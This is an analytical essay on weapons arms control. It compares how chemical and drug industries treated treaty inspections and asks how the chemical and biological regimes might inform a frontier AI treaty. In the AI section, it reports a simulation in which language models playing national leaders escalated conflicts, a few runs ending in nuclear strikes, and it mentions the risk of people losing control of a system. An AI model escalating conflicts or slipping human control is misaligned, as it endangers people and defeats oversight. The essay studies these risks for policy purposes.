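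The AI proposal is still largely untested. Smith, Brockmann and Bromley (2026), in *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation*, found that nobody had yet used AI tools to support the treaty's reporting. They suggest that a government could start by using software to check its own reports for inconsistencies. Using AI to judge other countries would be harder, because a system that learned only from public reports would have no information on most countries and would direct its scrutiny at the most open ones (Georgetown Security Studies Review).

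Members have been cautious about all of this. On 21 August 2026 the working group provisionally agreed on the part of its draft on confidence-building, after a Peruvian diplomat found wording that balanced changes to the forms against other voluntary measures. Iran and the United States had both asked for more time to consider the text, according to CBW Events.

### Do weak measures get in the way of strong ones?

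Some members regard voluntary measures as a distraction from verification, while others see them as a way to try out ideas for it. The first group's worry is reasonable, because diplomats can announce record numbers of reports as good news every year, even though those numbers measure only how many reports arrived. A government that opposes inspections, or one with a secret programme, can also point to its punctual reports as proof of good faith.

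The history gives this worry only limited support. The reports did not stop members from asking for more in 1991, when they expanded the reporting forms and began the VEREX study of verification. There is also little sign that the reports caused the United States to reject the protocol in 2001. It would probably have had the same objections without them.

There is some evidence of the opposite effect, that hopes for a stronger protocol held back the voluntary reports. The 1996 review conference did not change the reporting forms, and the support unit suggests this may have been because negotiators were considering whether to include them in the protocol. The number of reports fell from 52 that year to 38 in 1999. Other causes are possible, but governments had less reason to improve a voluntary system that they expected to replace.

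A similar pattern appeared in August 2025. Russia, Iran, Algeria and the African Group all told the working group that the reports were no substitute for verification, so few delegates seem to have confused the two. Yet Iran, which wants a legally binding agreement, also opposed a new process for updating the forms. It had reported only once between 2017 and 2021, though it has reported more regularly since. Algeria took the more persuasive position that members should improve the reports and negotiate verification at the same time.

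Supporters make two claims for the reports. The first is that they build habits, and the evidence for this is fairly good. Of the 128 countries that had sent a first report by 2020, 88 reported in at least half of the following years. By preparing the reports, officials learn where their country's laboratories are and whom to call, which they would also need to know if inspectors came. The chemical treaty requires every member to set up a national authority for much the same reason.

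The other claim is that the reports provide a baseline for questions, and sometimes they do. In August 2025 Belarus said it wanted more information about BioCity, a large biotechnology park in neighbouring Lithuania, and hoped that Lithuania would supply it through the annual reports. Belarus may have had political motives, but it could ask through an ordinary channel without making a formal accusation.

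Switzerland and Panama would like to use some of the reports as a basis for binding declarations. That would require a lot of rewriting. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency plus taking stock* (2025) records that the present reports could not serve as the model for declarations because they were not designed to assess compliance.

A baseline is also of little use if hardly anyone consults it. Switzerland has proposed a cheaper improvement, letting the support unit report on what the forms contain as well as count them. In the poll of contact points, 77% of respondents saw value in discussing the reports collectively. Even a short yearly discussion of gaps and contradictions would make careless reports more embarrassing. It would do less about dishonest ones unless the unit could also compare them with satellite images, scientific papers and other public evidence, which Iran has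 objected to letting it use.

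## Why did chemical companies back inspections when drug companies resisted them?

American chemical manufacturers advised the diplomats who wrote the chemical treaty, and in 1997 they lobbied the US Senate to approve it. When a biological protocol was drafted in the 1990s, American drug companies accepted investigations of suspected cheating but opposed routine visits to their plants. Both industries worried about trade secrets, but chemical firms had more to gain from a treaty, and the US government had brought them into the talks much earlier.

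### How the chemical industry changed sides

Part of the American chemical industry made poison gas during the First World War, and afterwards it lobbied successfully to stop the Senate from approving the Geneva Protocol, which the United States did not ratify until 1975. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study for Congress, traces the industry's change in position to the Vietnam War. Public anger over napalm and the herbicide Agent Orange convinced manufacturers that military work could seriously damage their image.

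In 1978 American negotiators invited the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main trade group, to advise them, and it began supporting a global ban that year. Its members no longer made chemical weapons, so a ban would cost them no business, and opposing one would make them look terrible. They also expected to do better by helping to shape a treaty than by waiting for governments to hand them a finished one.

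Producers in other countries remained divided over inspections through most of the 1980s. The spread of chemical weapons was drawing attention to the companies that sold the ingredients, including European firms linked to Libya's weapons programme. In September 1989 Australia's foreign minister, Gareth Evans, chaired a conference of governments and manufacturers in Canberra. Prime Minister Bob Hawke (1989) said 65 governments attended. The industry delegates represented about 95% of the world's chemical production.

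The manufacturers jointly promised to work with governments for a ban on chemical weapons. Australia's chief industry delegate, Tom Reynolds, said the global industry had never before made a joint statement "on anything", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms*. Developing countries were the last to agree, because they feared a ban would hold back their economies. Libya and Syria stayed away. Iran and Iraq, which had recently fought a war with chemical weapons, both endorsed the statement, which shows that signing required little of those who did.

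A more practical result of the conference was a forum of industry associations from the United States, Canada, Europe, Japan and Australia that met regularly in Geneva to advise the negotiators. The forum's experts helped write the procedures for inspecting commercial plants and the rules for protecting company secrets.

In June 1991 the associations went further and asked for more inspections, proposing random visits to any plant in the world capable of making chemical weapons or their ingredients. The draft treaty concentrated on plants that made dual-use chemicals, and most of those plants were in Western countries. Under the proposal, each plant would face only a small chance of a visit, competitors elsewhere would share the burden, and governments would find it harder to hide weapons production in ordinary factories.

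The US government at first liked industry's proposal to inspect more plants, then realised that it would expose some sensitive military sites to routine inspection. American negotiators narrowed the proposal, as did some developing countries that wanted to protect their young chemical industries. The final treaty covered many more plants than the earlier drafts, but fewer than industry had suggested. The Office of Technology Assessment says that American negotiators often cited companies' worries about secrets, although protecting national security information was a much greater problem in the talks.

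### Trial inspections

Governments tested the inspection procedures at working plants while still negotiating them. Australia submitted a paper on a trial inspection at a chemical plant in June 1986, according to the CBW Events archive. By March 1989 the United States, Sweden, Hungary, Italy, the Soviet Union and Brazil had recently inspected plants of their own and planned to exchange findings that spring.

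The American trial inspection lasted three days, at a plant in Gallipolis Ferry, West Virginia, that made chemicals usable in weapons. The plant's owner, a subsidiary of the Dutch company Akzo, volunteered. Officials of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency inspected it under an agreement with the manufacturers' association. Lewis (1989), in *Procedures Tested for a Chemical Arms Ban*, reported that the trials were also meant to get companies used to official inspectors.

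These trials could not settle the question of espionage, because a volunteer inspected by its own government has less to fear than a company inspected by foreigners. A different mock inspection gave more cause for concern. Kathleen Bailey, of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on 15 April 1997 that inspectors had taken samples outside a building where workers made rocket propellant. Analysis of the samples revealed the ingredients and a good deal about the manufacturing process, all of which was classified.

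William Reinsch, a Commerce Department official, replied that defence officials had developed procedures to control what the instruments showed and that the government would use managed access to keep inspectors away from secrets. Bailey answered that an inspector could collect a sample with a device disguised as a pen.

Experience has so far favored Reinsch's side of the argument. The International Council of Chemical Associations (ICCA), the industry's world body, reviewed the system for the treaty's 2008 review conference. Its paper, *The role of industry in the Chemical Weapons Convention*, reported no major problems with the OPCW's handling of confidential business information. A company might not know that an inspector had stolen a secret, but firms had good reason to complain if they suspected it, and eleven years of inspections had apparently produced no serious case.

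### The Senate vote and the threat to exports

The United States had signed the chemical treaty in 1993, but ratification required two-thirds of the Senate. Jesse Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, thought the treaty would burden business and fail to stop chemical weapons. At an April 1997 hearing, Fred Webber, president of the Chemical Manufacturers Association, presented a letter of support from its board, signed by executives of Dow, DuPont, Monsanto and other large producers.

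Helms objected that the association had only 191 member companies, while the treaty would affect at least 3,000 businesses. He quoted former defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld, who argued that large firms can cope with regulation and even benefit when it keeps smaller competitors out. This is a fair reason not to assume that big companies speak for a whole industry. Webber answered that a third of the association's members had sales below $100 million.

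The burden on small firms also looked lighter once officials described it. Reinsch estimated that about 2,000 plant sites would have to file declarations, over 90% of them on a simple three-page form, and that inspectors would visit about 40 sites a year. Senator Joe Biden, who supported the treaty, pointed out that a pipe company owner who testified against it would face no inspections. The National Federation of Independent Business, which represents small firms, denied opposing the treaty and said it did not expect its members to be affected, according to *Business backs the CWC*.

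Ralph Johnson of Dixie Chemical, a Texas firm, had a stronger objection. He feared that a visitor could work out the company's processes from how it arranged its equipment and what temperatures it used. Reinsch said the Commerce Department would meet with such a company before an inspection, learn what it wanted to hide and negotiate limits on what inspectors could see.

By then, countries that stayed out of the treaty also faced trade restrictions. Members may not sell Schedule 1 chemicals to non-members. The treaty extended that ban to Schedule 2 chemicals three years after it took effect, and for Schedule 3 chemicals it requires a certificate that the buyer will not use them for weapons. The United States had pressed for these restrictions under Presidents Reagan and Bush to push reluctant countries into joining. If the Senate rejected the treaty, America's allies would have to apply them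 to American companies.

The manufacturers' association estimated that the restrictions could put $600 million of sales a year at risk, according to *Industry strongly supports CWC*, by the White House Working Group on the Chemical Weapons Convention. That was about 1% of American chemical exports, which were then worth about $60 billion a year. Losing those sales would have hurt the firms that made the restricted chemicals, but it would not have threatened the industry as a whole.

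Critics attributed the industry's position to greed. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* suggested that manufacturers might be hoping to sell more dangerous chemicals to countries like Iran. Webber told the senators that such charges outraged him and that his industry had long supported strict export controls. The dates partly support him, because the association had backed a ban since 1978, about fourteen years before negotiators finished the treaty and its trade rules. Fear of losing exports probably explains the urgency of the lobbying in 1997 better than it explains the original decision to back a ban.

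Webber gave another commercial reason, that the treaty would make other countries do what the United States was already doing. American firms worked under strict export laws, and the government was destroying its chemical weapons. The treaty would impose similar costs on foreign competitors.

The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April 1997, according to the Congressional Research Service. That was seven more votes than it needed. Tucker (1998), in *Strengthening the BWC*, judged that the industry's endorsement had been crucial. That seems plausible because the margin was small and many senators who disliked the treaty had argued partly that it would harm business.

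### What the drug companies wanted

The leading drug trade group, the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), said in May 1996 that it supported the aims of the biological weapons treaty and accepted that a protocol could reduce the threat from these weapons. But it wanted inspectors to visit a company only after a formal allegation that someone had broken the treaty.

Even then, PhRMA wanted three-quarters of the new organisation's governing council to vote for an inspection before it could start. Under the chemical treaty, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. PhRMA's rule would have let just over a quarter of the council block any inspection by abstaining. PhRMA also wanted each company to have the final decision on what counted as a trade secret.

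Drug companies resisted inspections mainly because of the value of what inspectors might see. A maker of bulk chemicals earns much of its money by producing well-known substances efficiently, but a drug company may spend years and many millions of dollars on one product. Tucker reports that the DNA sequences in the engineered microbe used to make human insulin had been valued at over $1 billion. A thief might need only a few cells of the microbe to obtain them.

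Reputation also gave drug firms a reason to resist inspections. Chemical companies, still associated with Agent Orange, could improve their image by welcoming inspectors. Vaccine makers had no such image to repair, and a visit by weapons inspectors might make people suspect them of weapons work. Gillian Woollett of PhRMA warned that an unfounded allegation could seriously damage a company's reputation. PhRMA also feared that hostile governments would request visits to harass American firms or spy on them.

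Finally, the drug companies doubted that routine visits would achieve anything. They argued that a government making germ weapons would be more likely to use a secret site than a declared vaccine plant, and that a clever one could hide the work even at a declared plant. The US and Japanese governments made the same argument. Britain and most other European governments replied that random visits would help keep declarations accurate and deter governments from misusing declared plants.

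Drug companies were already used to inspections, because medical regulators regularly check how they make their products. The chemical weapons scholar Julian Perry Robinson argued that it would be hard to secretly make weapons in a factory under such supervision. The companies' experience with regulators weakens the claim that drug plants could not cope with weapons inspections, but Robinson's argument supports the industry's view that inspectors would find little there.

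PhRMA's distrust came partly from how officials had treated the industry. In February 1994, Russian officials visited a Pfizer plant in Indiana under the agreement on mutual visits that followed the exposure of Biopreparat. The State Department handled the visit badly, and other companies became warier of foreign inspectors. The White House largely left drug companies out of the first years of the protocol talks. In September 1997, PhRMA representatives went to the National Security Council's staff to demand an American position that would protect their secrets. Officials produced one the following January without consulting them.

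That position was a compromise among American agencies, and it gave drug companies much of what they wanted. The United States ruled out random visits but accepted compulsory ones to clear up doubts about a country's declarations. It also proposed requiring a simple majority of the council to approve a challenge inspection. PhRMA remained critical, and Tucker blames this partly on its exclusion. He warned that the bad relationship could cause the protocol to fail in the Senate.

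In August 2000, experts from PhRMA's committee on the treaty, including managers from Merck and Glaxo Wellcome, published a joint article with members of the Federation of American Scientists, who wanted a strong protocol. The article, *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States* (Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues, 2000), reported that both groups supported yearly declarations and challenge investigations. They still disagreed about other visits, which the Federation's members considered essential.

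The article also proposed terms for an American law to carry out the protocol. Site managers, not government officials, would decide what inspectors could see in private plants. Companies would help write and approve the declarations about their own facilities and could comment on proposed inspectors. According to the article, passing such a law before ratification would win more support from industry. So PhRMA's resistance was partly a negotiating position, though nobody found out what it would have accepted.

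### Did the drug industry sink the protocol?

Concern about proprietary information was one of the reasons the United States gave in July 2001 for rejecting a biological verification system, but it was probably not the main one. Wasil and colleagues attribute the rejection to this concern in their study of lessons for AI.

The fullest evidence is in Donald Mahley's speech announcing the decision, *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001). He discussed company secrets at some length, saying that even a plant's capacity could reveal the size of a firm's market and that a competitor might learn from the layout of the plant's equipment. He thought the draft's safeguards were not enough.

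But Mahley mainly argued that the protocol would not work. The chemicals needed for nerve agents come from a limited number of recognisable plants, he said, whereas the United States alone had thousands or even tens of thousands of facilities that might be relevant to the biological treaty. Governments would declare an almost random selection of such facilities, and inspectors would visit a random selection of those declared. Most visits would be in countries unlikely to be making weapons. American officials had also considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and concluded that even these would not produce reliable information. If they believed that, drug companies could not have saved the protocol by agreeing to more visits.

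The government also had its own secrets to protect. Mahley said the United States had the largest biodefence programme of any country in the talks and therefore more national security interests at risk. Some of that work, including the small germ factory, was still secret when he spoke. The Defense Department had long considered the biological treaty essentially unverifiable and had wanted weaker inspections for reasons unrelated to drug patents. Mahley also objected to some countries' demands that the protocol end separate export controls.

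Industry may have had more influence indirectly. PhRMA pressed for limits on inspections, and negotiators weakened the visits partly to satisfy such concerns. American officials then rejected the protocol as too weak to catch anyone. This effect is hard to measure because the Defense, Energy and Commerce departments were asking for similar limits at the same time.

The government would probably have rejected the protocol even if drug companies had said nothing. But rejecting it would have been politically harder if drug companies had supported it as firmly as chemical companies supported their treaty, because officials could not have claimed to be protecting an industry that was asking for inspections.

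Some drug experts later tried to show that inspections were possible. In 2004 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, brought together more than a dozen senior scientists and managers from the industry to plan trial inspections. It concluded that drug and biotechnology firms could be as useful to the biological treaty as chemical firms had been to the chemical treaty. But the drug industry's plans came three years after the protocol had failed, whereas the chemical industry had taken part in such trials years before its treaty was finished.

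### Controls without inspectors

Governments and companies have also built several looser systems around the two treaties. The oldest is the Australia Group, which a number of industrialised countries formed in 1984 after chemical attacks in the Iran–Iraq War. It has no charter and works by consensus. Members agree on lists of chemicals, germs, toxins and equipment, and each requires its own companies to get a licence before exporting them. By 1998 the group had 30 members, and its lists included 20 viruses, 13 bacteria and equipment such as fermentation tanks and freeze-dryers.

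The Australia Group's agreement is not legally binding, but a company that ships a listed item without a licence can be prosecuted in its own country. Members are expected to refuse a licence if they fear that the buyer will make weapons, according to Pearls and Irritations' *The Australia Group at 40*. The lists can also change much faster than a treaty, because a few like-minded governments can add an item without asking the rest of the world.

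The Australia Group's weakness is that the countries it restricts have no say in its controls. In the protocol talks, Brazil, China, India, Iran and Pakistan called the controls discriminatory and wanted to abolish them between members of the biological treaty. India proposed that any member should be able to buy controlled germs and equipment after filling in a certificate about their use. The Australia Group has argued that its licences help members keep their promise not to help anyone make chemical weapons, and that they restrict only trade that might contribute to making them. Tucker thought the controls had generally slowed known weapons programmes, although buyers sometimes got around them.

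The chemical industry has a voluntary code called Responsible Care, under which companies promise to keep improving their safety, health and environmental record beyond what the law requires. Companies also commit to product stewardship, which means taking responsibility for their chemicals throughout the supply chain. National associations in 45 countries had adopted the code by 2008. ICCA describes its support for the chemical treaty as a natural extension of this code. The code probably helps firms prepare for inspections, because it encourages good records and regular audits. But it was not designed to find weapons, and ICCA acknowledged that few politicians would let voluntary controls replace compulsory ones.

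In biology, the most important private safeguard is probably the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Companies make DNA from genetic sequences that customers send them, then ship it. Someone could use this service to obtain part of a dangerous virus without handling a natural sample. Many large suppliers therefore compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and check who the customer is. If an order matches, an employee examines it and may ask why the customer needs it. Since 2009, a group of these firms, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, has shared a screening standard.

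A company that screens DNA orders pays for software and staff, and it may lose impatient customers to rivals that don't screen. This gives careful suppliers a reason to want a legal requirement. An American framework of April 2024 told federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screen, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. Neither measure required every supplier to screen, so a privately funded buyer could still look for one that didn't. Patrick and Barton (2024), in *Mitigating Risks from Gene Editing and Synthetic Biology*, listed stricter screening among the most urgent steps for governments.

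The OPCW has now adopted a similar idea for chemicals. At its annual conference in late 2026, it launched guidelines on know-your-customer checks, in which a supplier finds out who a buyer is and what the goods are for. *OPCW launches KYC guidelines to prevent diversion of chemicals for illicit use* (Indian Chemical News, 2026) reports that the guidelines are meant to help companies recognise suspicious orders for chemicals that could go into weapons, illegal drugs or explosives. Online sales and long supply chains have made such orders harder to notice.

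These checks could fill a gap. OPCW inspectors visit large producers, but a terrorist is more likely to buy a small amount from a distributor, perhaps of a chemical that is not on any schedule. A sales clerk may be the only person able to question the purchase. However, the guidelines are only "indicative", so a company that ignores them breaks no international rule. They are also too new for anyone to know how many companies will use them.

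### When firms accepted binding rules

The order of events gives some idea of what mattered, though two industries are a small sample and they differed in several ways at once. Chemical manufacturers started supporting a ban before anyone could tell them how inspections would work or how much trade they might lose. At that point they had a damaged reputation, no weapons business to protect and an invitation to advise the negotiators. Drug companies had no weapons business either, yet they resisted inspections, so having no weapons business may be necessary for support but was clearly not enough.

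Chemical firms found it easier to support a ban in principle than to accept inspectors. In return for accepting them, the firms wanted their secrets protected, and they helped write and test the inspection rules. Webber told the Senate that protecting confidential information had been his industry's top priority and that companies had repeatedly tested the procedures. PhRMA asked for similar protection in its white paper, but its members had more valuable secrets and much less experience of seeing the safeguards work.

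Chemical firms also wanted the rules to apply to their competitors, which explains why they asked for more inspections in 1991. This was still a concern after the treaty took effect. In 2008, ICCA complained that over half of the member countries had not passed all the necessary laws. Countries also used different thresholds, ranging from 0 to 80%, for when a mixture containing a listed chemical had to be reported. Companies that obeyed the rules therefore faced extra work that some of their rivals avoided.

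The trade limits gave chemical companies a reason to want their own government in the treaty, because exporters would have faced new restrictions within a few years if the Senate vote had failed. Nothing in PhRMA's 1996 position suggests that drug companies expected to lose sales if the United States stayed out of the biological protocol. If those negotiations failed, things would go on as before for them.

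The chemical industry's support had limits. ICCA argued in 2008 that routine inspections were meant to build confidence, not to detect violations, and that governments should pursue suspicions through challenge inspections, not tougher routine ones. PhRMA had earlier taken a similar position, accepting only inspections based on an allegation. Governments have been reluctant to request such inspections under the chemical treaty. If they had been as reluctant under a biological protocol written to PhRMA's wishes, inspectors might never have entered a drug plant.

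## Is frontier AI more like chemistry or biology for a treaty-maker?

Training a frontier model resembles large-scale chemical production, because it needs big sites that outsiders can find. A finished model is more like a germ, because anyone who obtains one copy can make more. Governments, companies and ordinary users all want capable models, whereas few people have any use for nerve gas, and this makes a treaty on AI harder to agree than one on chemical or biological weapons. How much each point matters depends on what the treaty would govern, and people who compare AI with older weapons often have different things in mind.

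### Three things a treaty might govern

Some have in mind military AI, which *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) defines as systems that a country's armed forces develop, operate or use. It includes drones that pick their own targets and software that recommends targets to commanders.

Others worry about AI that helps people make weapons, such as a commercial model that could guide a user through synthesizing a nerve agent. The OPCW's 2026 report on AI noted that such tools are already transforming chemical research, according to Tech Policy Press' *The World Has Arms Control Regimes*. The chemical and biological treaties forbid governments to develop these weapons by any method, including AI. But a company that releases a model for ordinary use has no hostile purpose, even if one of its customers does. Shaw, Herzog and Potter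 (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, argue that decisions about whether and how to release advanced models can directly affect the risk from weapons of mass destruction. They add that AI companies can change global security faster than governments can write rules.

The broadest kind of treaty would govern all frontier AI, whoever owns it and whatever it is for. One example is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It is meant to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Its notes compare the danger of a country outside the treaty building even one such system to the danger of a mass nuclear exchange. On this view, a model could cause a catastrophe even if its makers meant well.

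In practice these categories overlap. Fujimoto and Benz point out that defence contractors have partnered with AI companies to build military tools on frontier models. A limit on frontier models would therefore affect armies too, but a ban on certain military systems would not restrict the civilian models they are built on.

### Two theories of when arms control works

In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre explain the record of past treaties by how desirable and feasible they were. A treaty is desirable if governments think a weapon's horrors outweigh its military value. The horrors may include cruelty to soldiers, indiscriminate killing of civilians or a danger to political stability. Feasibility depends on whether the rule is clear, whether states can comply with it and check on one another, and how many of them must agree.

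Lamberth and Scharre conclude that arms control succeeds most often with weapons that are not especially valuable. Their main example compares nuclear and chemical weapons. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible, yet the states that have them keep them because nothing else is as politically effective. Chemical weapons are less valuable, and nearly every government has renounced them.

They also find that simple bans have held up better in war than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. Early in the Second World War, Germany and Britain both tried to avoid bombing cities. In August 1940 German bombers strayed off course and hit central London, Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and the restraint collapsed. This example is worrying for military AI because an autonomous weapon might break a rule without anyone ordering it to.

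*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) focuses on what inspectors can learn. It considers two features of a technology. Distinguishability is how easily outsiders can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and integration is how widely armies and the economy use it. When the uses look alike, inspectors have to look closely to catch cheating, but if the technology is also widely used, close inspection exposes secrets unrelated to the treaty.

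A technology with both problems falls into what Vaynman and Volpe call a "dead zone", where any inspection strict enough to catch cheating would reveal too much. They classified 24 military technologies and put five in the zone: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and, since about 1970, space technology. The only agreement they found there was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections. Civilian and military chemistry are hard to tell apart, but chemical technology falls outside the zone because chemical weapons had only a small role in most armed forces. Inspectors looking for them would therefore learn little about the rest of an army.

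Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone. Military systems will look like civilian ones from the outside, and inspecting the code to tell them apart may also reveal how other weapons and products work. They suggest that governments regulate how states use AI rather than what they possess, although other states could then respond only after the damage is done.

The theory fits the two weapons treaties well, but five technologies are a small sample for predicting the future of a sixth. A technology can also move between categories. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s only the missiles were in underground silos, so American intelligence could tell them from space rockets, and negotiators no longer needed inspections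 to reach a deal. Armies and companies could similarly make AI easier to inspect by using separate data centres, though they would need a reason to accept the extra cost.

The prediction is also mainly about military AI. A rule covering every very large training run would apply to both civilian and military models, so inspectors would not have to tell them apart.

### Comparing the features

| Feature | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons | Frontier AI |
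|---|---|---|---|
| Military value | Limited; other weapons can usually do the job | Doubtful; slow and hard to control | High, in intelligence, cyber operations, logistics and weapons |
| Economic value | None for the weapons, very large for the industry | None for the weapons, very large for the industry | Very large for the models themselves |
| Visibility of production | Large plants are visible, small batches are not | A small laboratory may be enough to start | Large data centres for training, much less equipment for use |
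| Scarce inputs | Some precursors | Few | Advanced chips |
| Ease of copying | Every batch needs new ingredients | A small sample can grow into a large stock | A file can be copied exactly |
| Telling uses apart | Hard at a plant, easier with a sample | Often hard even with a sample | Very hard; one model can serve both uses |
| Actors | Governments and chemical firms, sometimes terrorists | Governments and thousands of laboratories, possibly terrorists | A few developers at the frontier, a vast number of users |
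| Speed of change | Slow | Faster | Very fast |
| Harm by accident | Usually local | Can spread from person to person | Could reach far beyond the developer |

AI looks most like chemistry during training. Lamberth and Scharre describe leading models training on thousands of specialised chips for weeks at a time, which takes buildings, money and electricity that are difficult to hide. But an observer outside the building can't tell what is happening inside, just as an observer outside a pesticide plant can't tell whether someone is making nerve agents there.

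Chips may give a treaty-maker more control than most chemical ingredients do. Chlorine is sold almost everywhere, whereas one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced chips and depends on machines from one Dutch firm, ASML. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares advanced chips with nuclear material because both are countable, take a lot of capital to make and have concentrated supply chains.

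That advantage may not last. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI has no real counterpart to enriched uranium. It cites reports of large-scale chip smuggling into China and predicts that Chinese firms will learn to make advanced chips themselves. Better methods also reduce the number of chips a developer needs. According to Lamberth and Scharre, the computing needed to reach a fixed score on one image-recognition test halved every nine months between 2012 and 2021. At that rate, a task that took 16,000 chips would take 1,000 three years later. Language models may improve at a different pace, but the computing they need for a given result is also falling. Chip controls are therefore better at keeping the newest capabilities scarce than at keeping any particular capability scarce forever.

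#### After training

Once a model exists, biology is a better guide than chemistry. A government that wants a second tonne of sarin has to buy more ingredients and run the plant again, and each step gives inspectors another chance to notice. A single copy of a model is enough to make any number more, just as a small stock of microbes can be grown into a large one, so counting copies would be as pointless as weighing the microbes.

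A stolen model takes less work to misuse than a microbe. Someone who grows anthrax still has to turn it into a weapon, while someone who steals a model has the finished product and can adapt it with a little extra training. But a model is easier to control in that it needs chips to run, while a microbe needs only nutrients to grow. A thief with few chips could ask a stolen model for advice but could not run thousands of copies at once.

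Copies of AI models can leak, as Meta's LLaMA did when it appeared on an internet forum after the company tried to limit access. Some developers also publish their models deliberately. Lamberth and Scharre report that open equivalents of OpenAI's GPT-3 and DALL·E appeared within 14 and 15 months, respectively, and open models now trail the frontier by less than that.

The United States classed strong encryption software, another technology that spreads by copying, as a munition and restricted its export for about two decades, but determined foreign users got it anyway, according to Vermeer's RAND study, *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024). American firms lost sales to foreign competitors, and the weakened versions made for export left security holes that researchers were still finding in 2023. Vermeer also studied nuclear technology, the internet and genetic engineering,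 and concludes that effective controls mostly depend on physical things that someone can monitor.

None of Vermeer's four cases fits AI completely, so he matches them to possible futures. If AI is very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on hardware that governments can monitor, something like nuclear governance may suit it. If the risks are small, private standards bodies like those that run the internet would suit it better. If AI is dangerous but cheap to build, Vermeer's example is genetic engineering, where scientists paused risky experiments in the 1970s until they had agreed on safety rules. Frontier AI seems to meet more than one of these conditions over time. A new model is expensive and depends on scarce hardware, but a few years later many people may be able to build or download an equivalent.

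#### Telling uses apart

Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, consider dual use a harder problem for AI than for chemistry, because sarin has no civilian use while the same cluster of chips can train a medical model or a cyber weapon. Their example compares a finished weapon with a production site. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) more fairly compares data centres with the chemical plants and precursors that have both civilian and military uses.

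Even so, Andersson Sundén and colleagues are right about the difficulty, which for AI comes at the next step. An inspector with doubts about a chemical plant can test a sample for sarin, but AI has no equivalent ingredient. Much the same knowledge may allow a model to help with a vaccine or a weapon, so an inspector would have to test what the model can do and then judge whether that is dangerous.

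Fujimoto and Benz make a similar point about nuclear arms control. American inspectors had to distinguish the Soviet SS-20 missile, which a 1987 treaty banned, from the SS-25, which it allowed. The two looked identical from outside, but inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. Fujimoto and Benz know of no comparably objective measurement for AI. Research into the inner workings of models may eventually provide one, but they think its methods are not yet mature enough to convince every expert.

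Changing software is also much faster than rebuilding a missile or converting a pesticide plant. Lamberth and Scharre note that a state could show inspectors a permitted version of a weapon's software and install a forbidden one after they left.

#### Actors, speed and accidents

The small number of actors favours a treaty on frontier models. Lamberth and Scharre argue that agreements are easier when fewer countries have to join, and they describe the United States and China as the world's major AI powers. A treaty on training could start with those two and the countries that supply their chips, whereas a treaty on the use of AI would have to cover almost everyone.

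Private companies play a larger part in frontier AI than they did in chemical and biological weapons programmes, which governments ran even when firms supplied ingredients. AI companies decide what to build, and armies buy or adapt it later. A government could sign a treaty on frontier AI and know less about the technology than the companies it had promised to control.

The speed at which AI changes is a strong reason not to copy the chemical treaty in detail. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say the treaty's inspection rules have aged well because chemical weapons have changed little, and they put the cycle of change in AI capabilities at 6 to 24 months. Members took 22 years to first amend the treaty's schedules, which is long enough for 11 AI cycles even at the slower pace.

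The general purpose criterion in both weapons treaties is least useful for accidents, because it depends on intent and so doesn't cover a developer who causes harm without meaning to. For military AI, part of the worry is that a system will escalate a crisis. Fujimoto and Benz describe an experiment in which five language models acted as national leaders in simulated conflicts. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and a few runs ended in nuclear strikes. Those models are old now, but a later study of 12 newer ones produced similar results. For frontier AI as such, the feared accident is that people lose control of a system. A treaty to prevent that would need safety standards for well-meaning developers, which neither weapons treaty provides.

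### A less favourable scorecard

Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a working paper first posted in 2025, compares AI with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons on eight dimensions:

- strategic value;
- whether military and economic motives converge;
- whether civilian and military uses can be separated;
- ease of verification;
- the cost to a country's reputation;
- the availability of substitutes;
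- barriers to entry;
- the time available for negotiation.

AI comes out worse on most of them. Dasdan adds two points that the theories above leave out. Leading in AI earns a country prestige, whereas building chemical weapons earns it contempt. An army without nerve gas can use explosives instead, but Dasdan sees no close substitute for AI in war or business.

Dasdan describes these ratings as personal, qualitative judgements, and the total should not count for much. Several dimensions overlap, since AI scores badly on strategic value, convergence and separability for largely the same reason, which is that armies and businesses use the same technology. Chemical and biological weapons also share a column, although the treaties on them have worked very differently. The rating for negotiating time rests on a conjecture that governments will have less time than the decades they took to ban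 gas. Dasdan does credit AI with two helpful features, that outsiders can partly observe large-scale computing and that the frontier is expensive to enter.

The older treaties can still be relevant to AI despite the many differences between the technologies. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history and found that many of their lessons did not require the technologies to be alike. It is also useful to learn that a policy that succeeded for another technology would probably fail for AI.

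### Would states give up something so useful?

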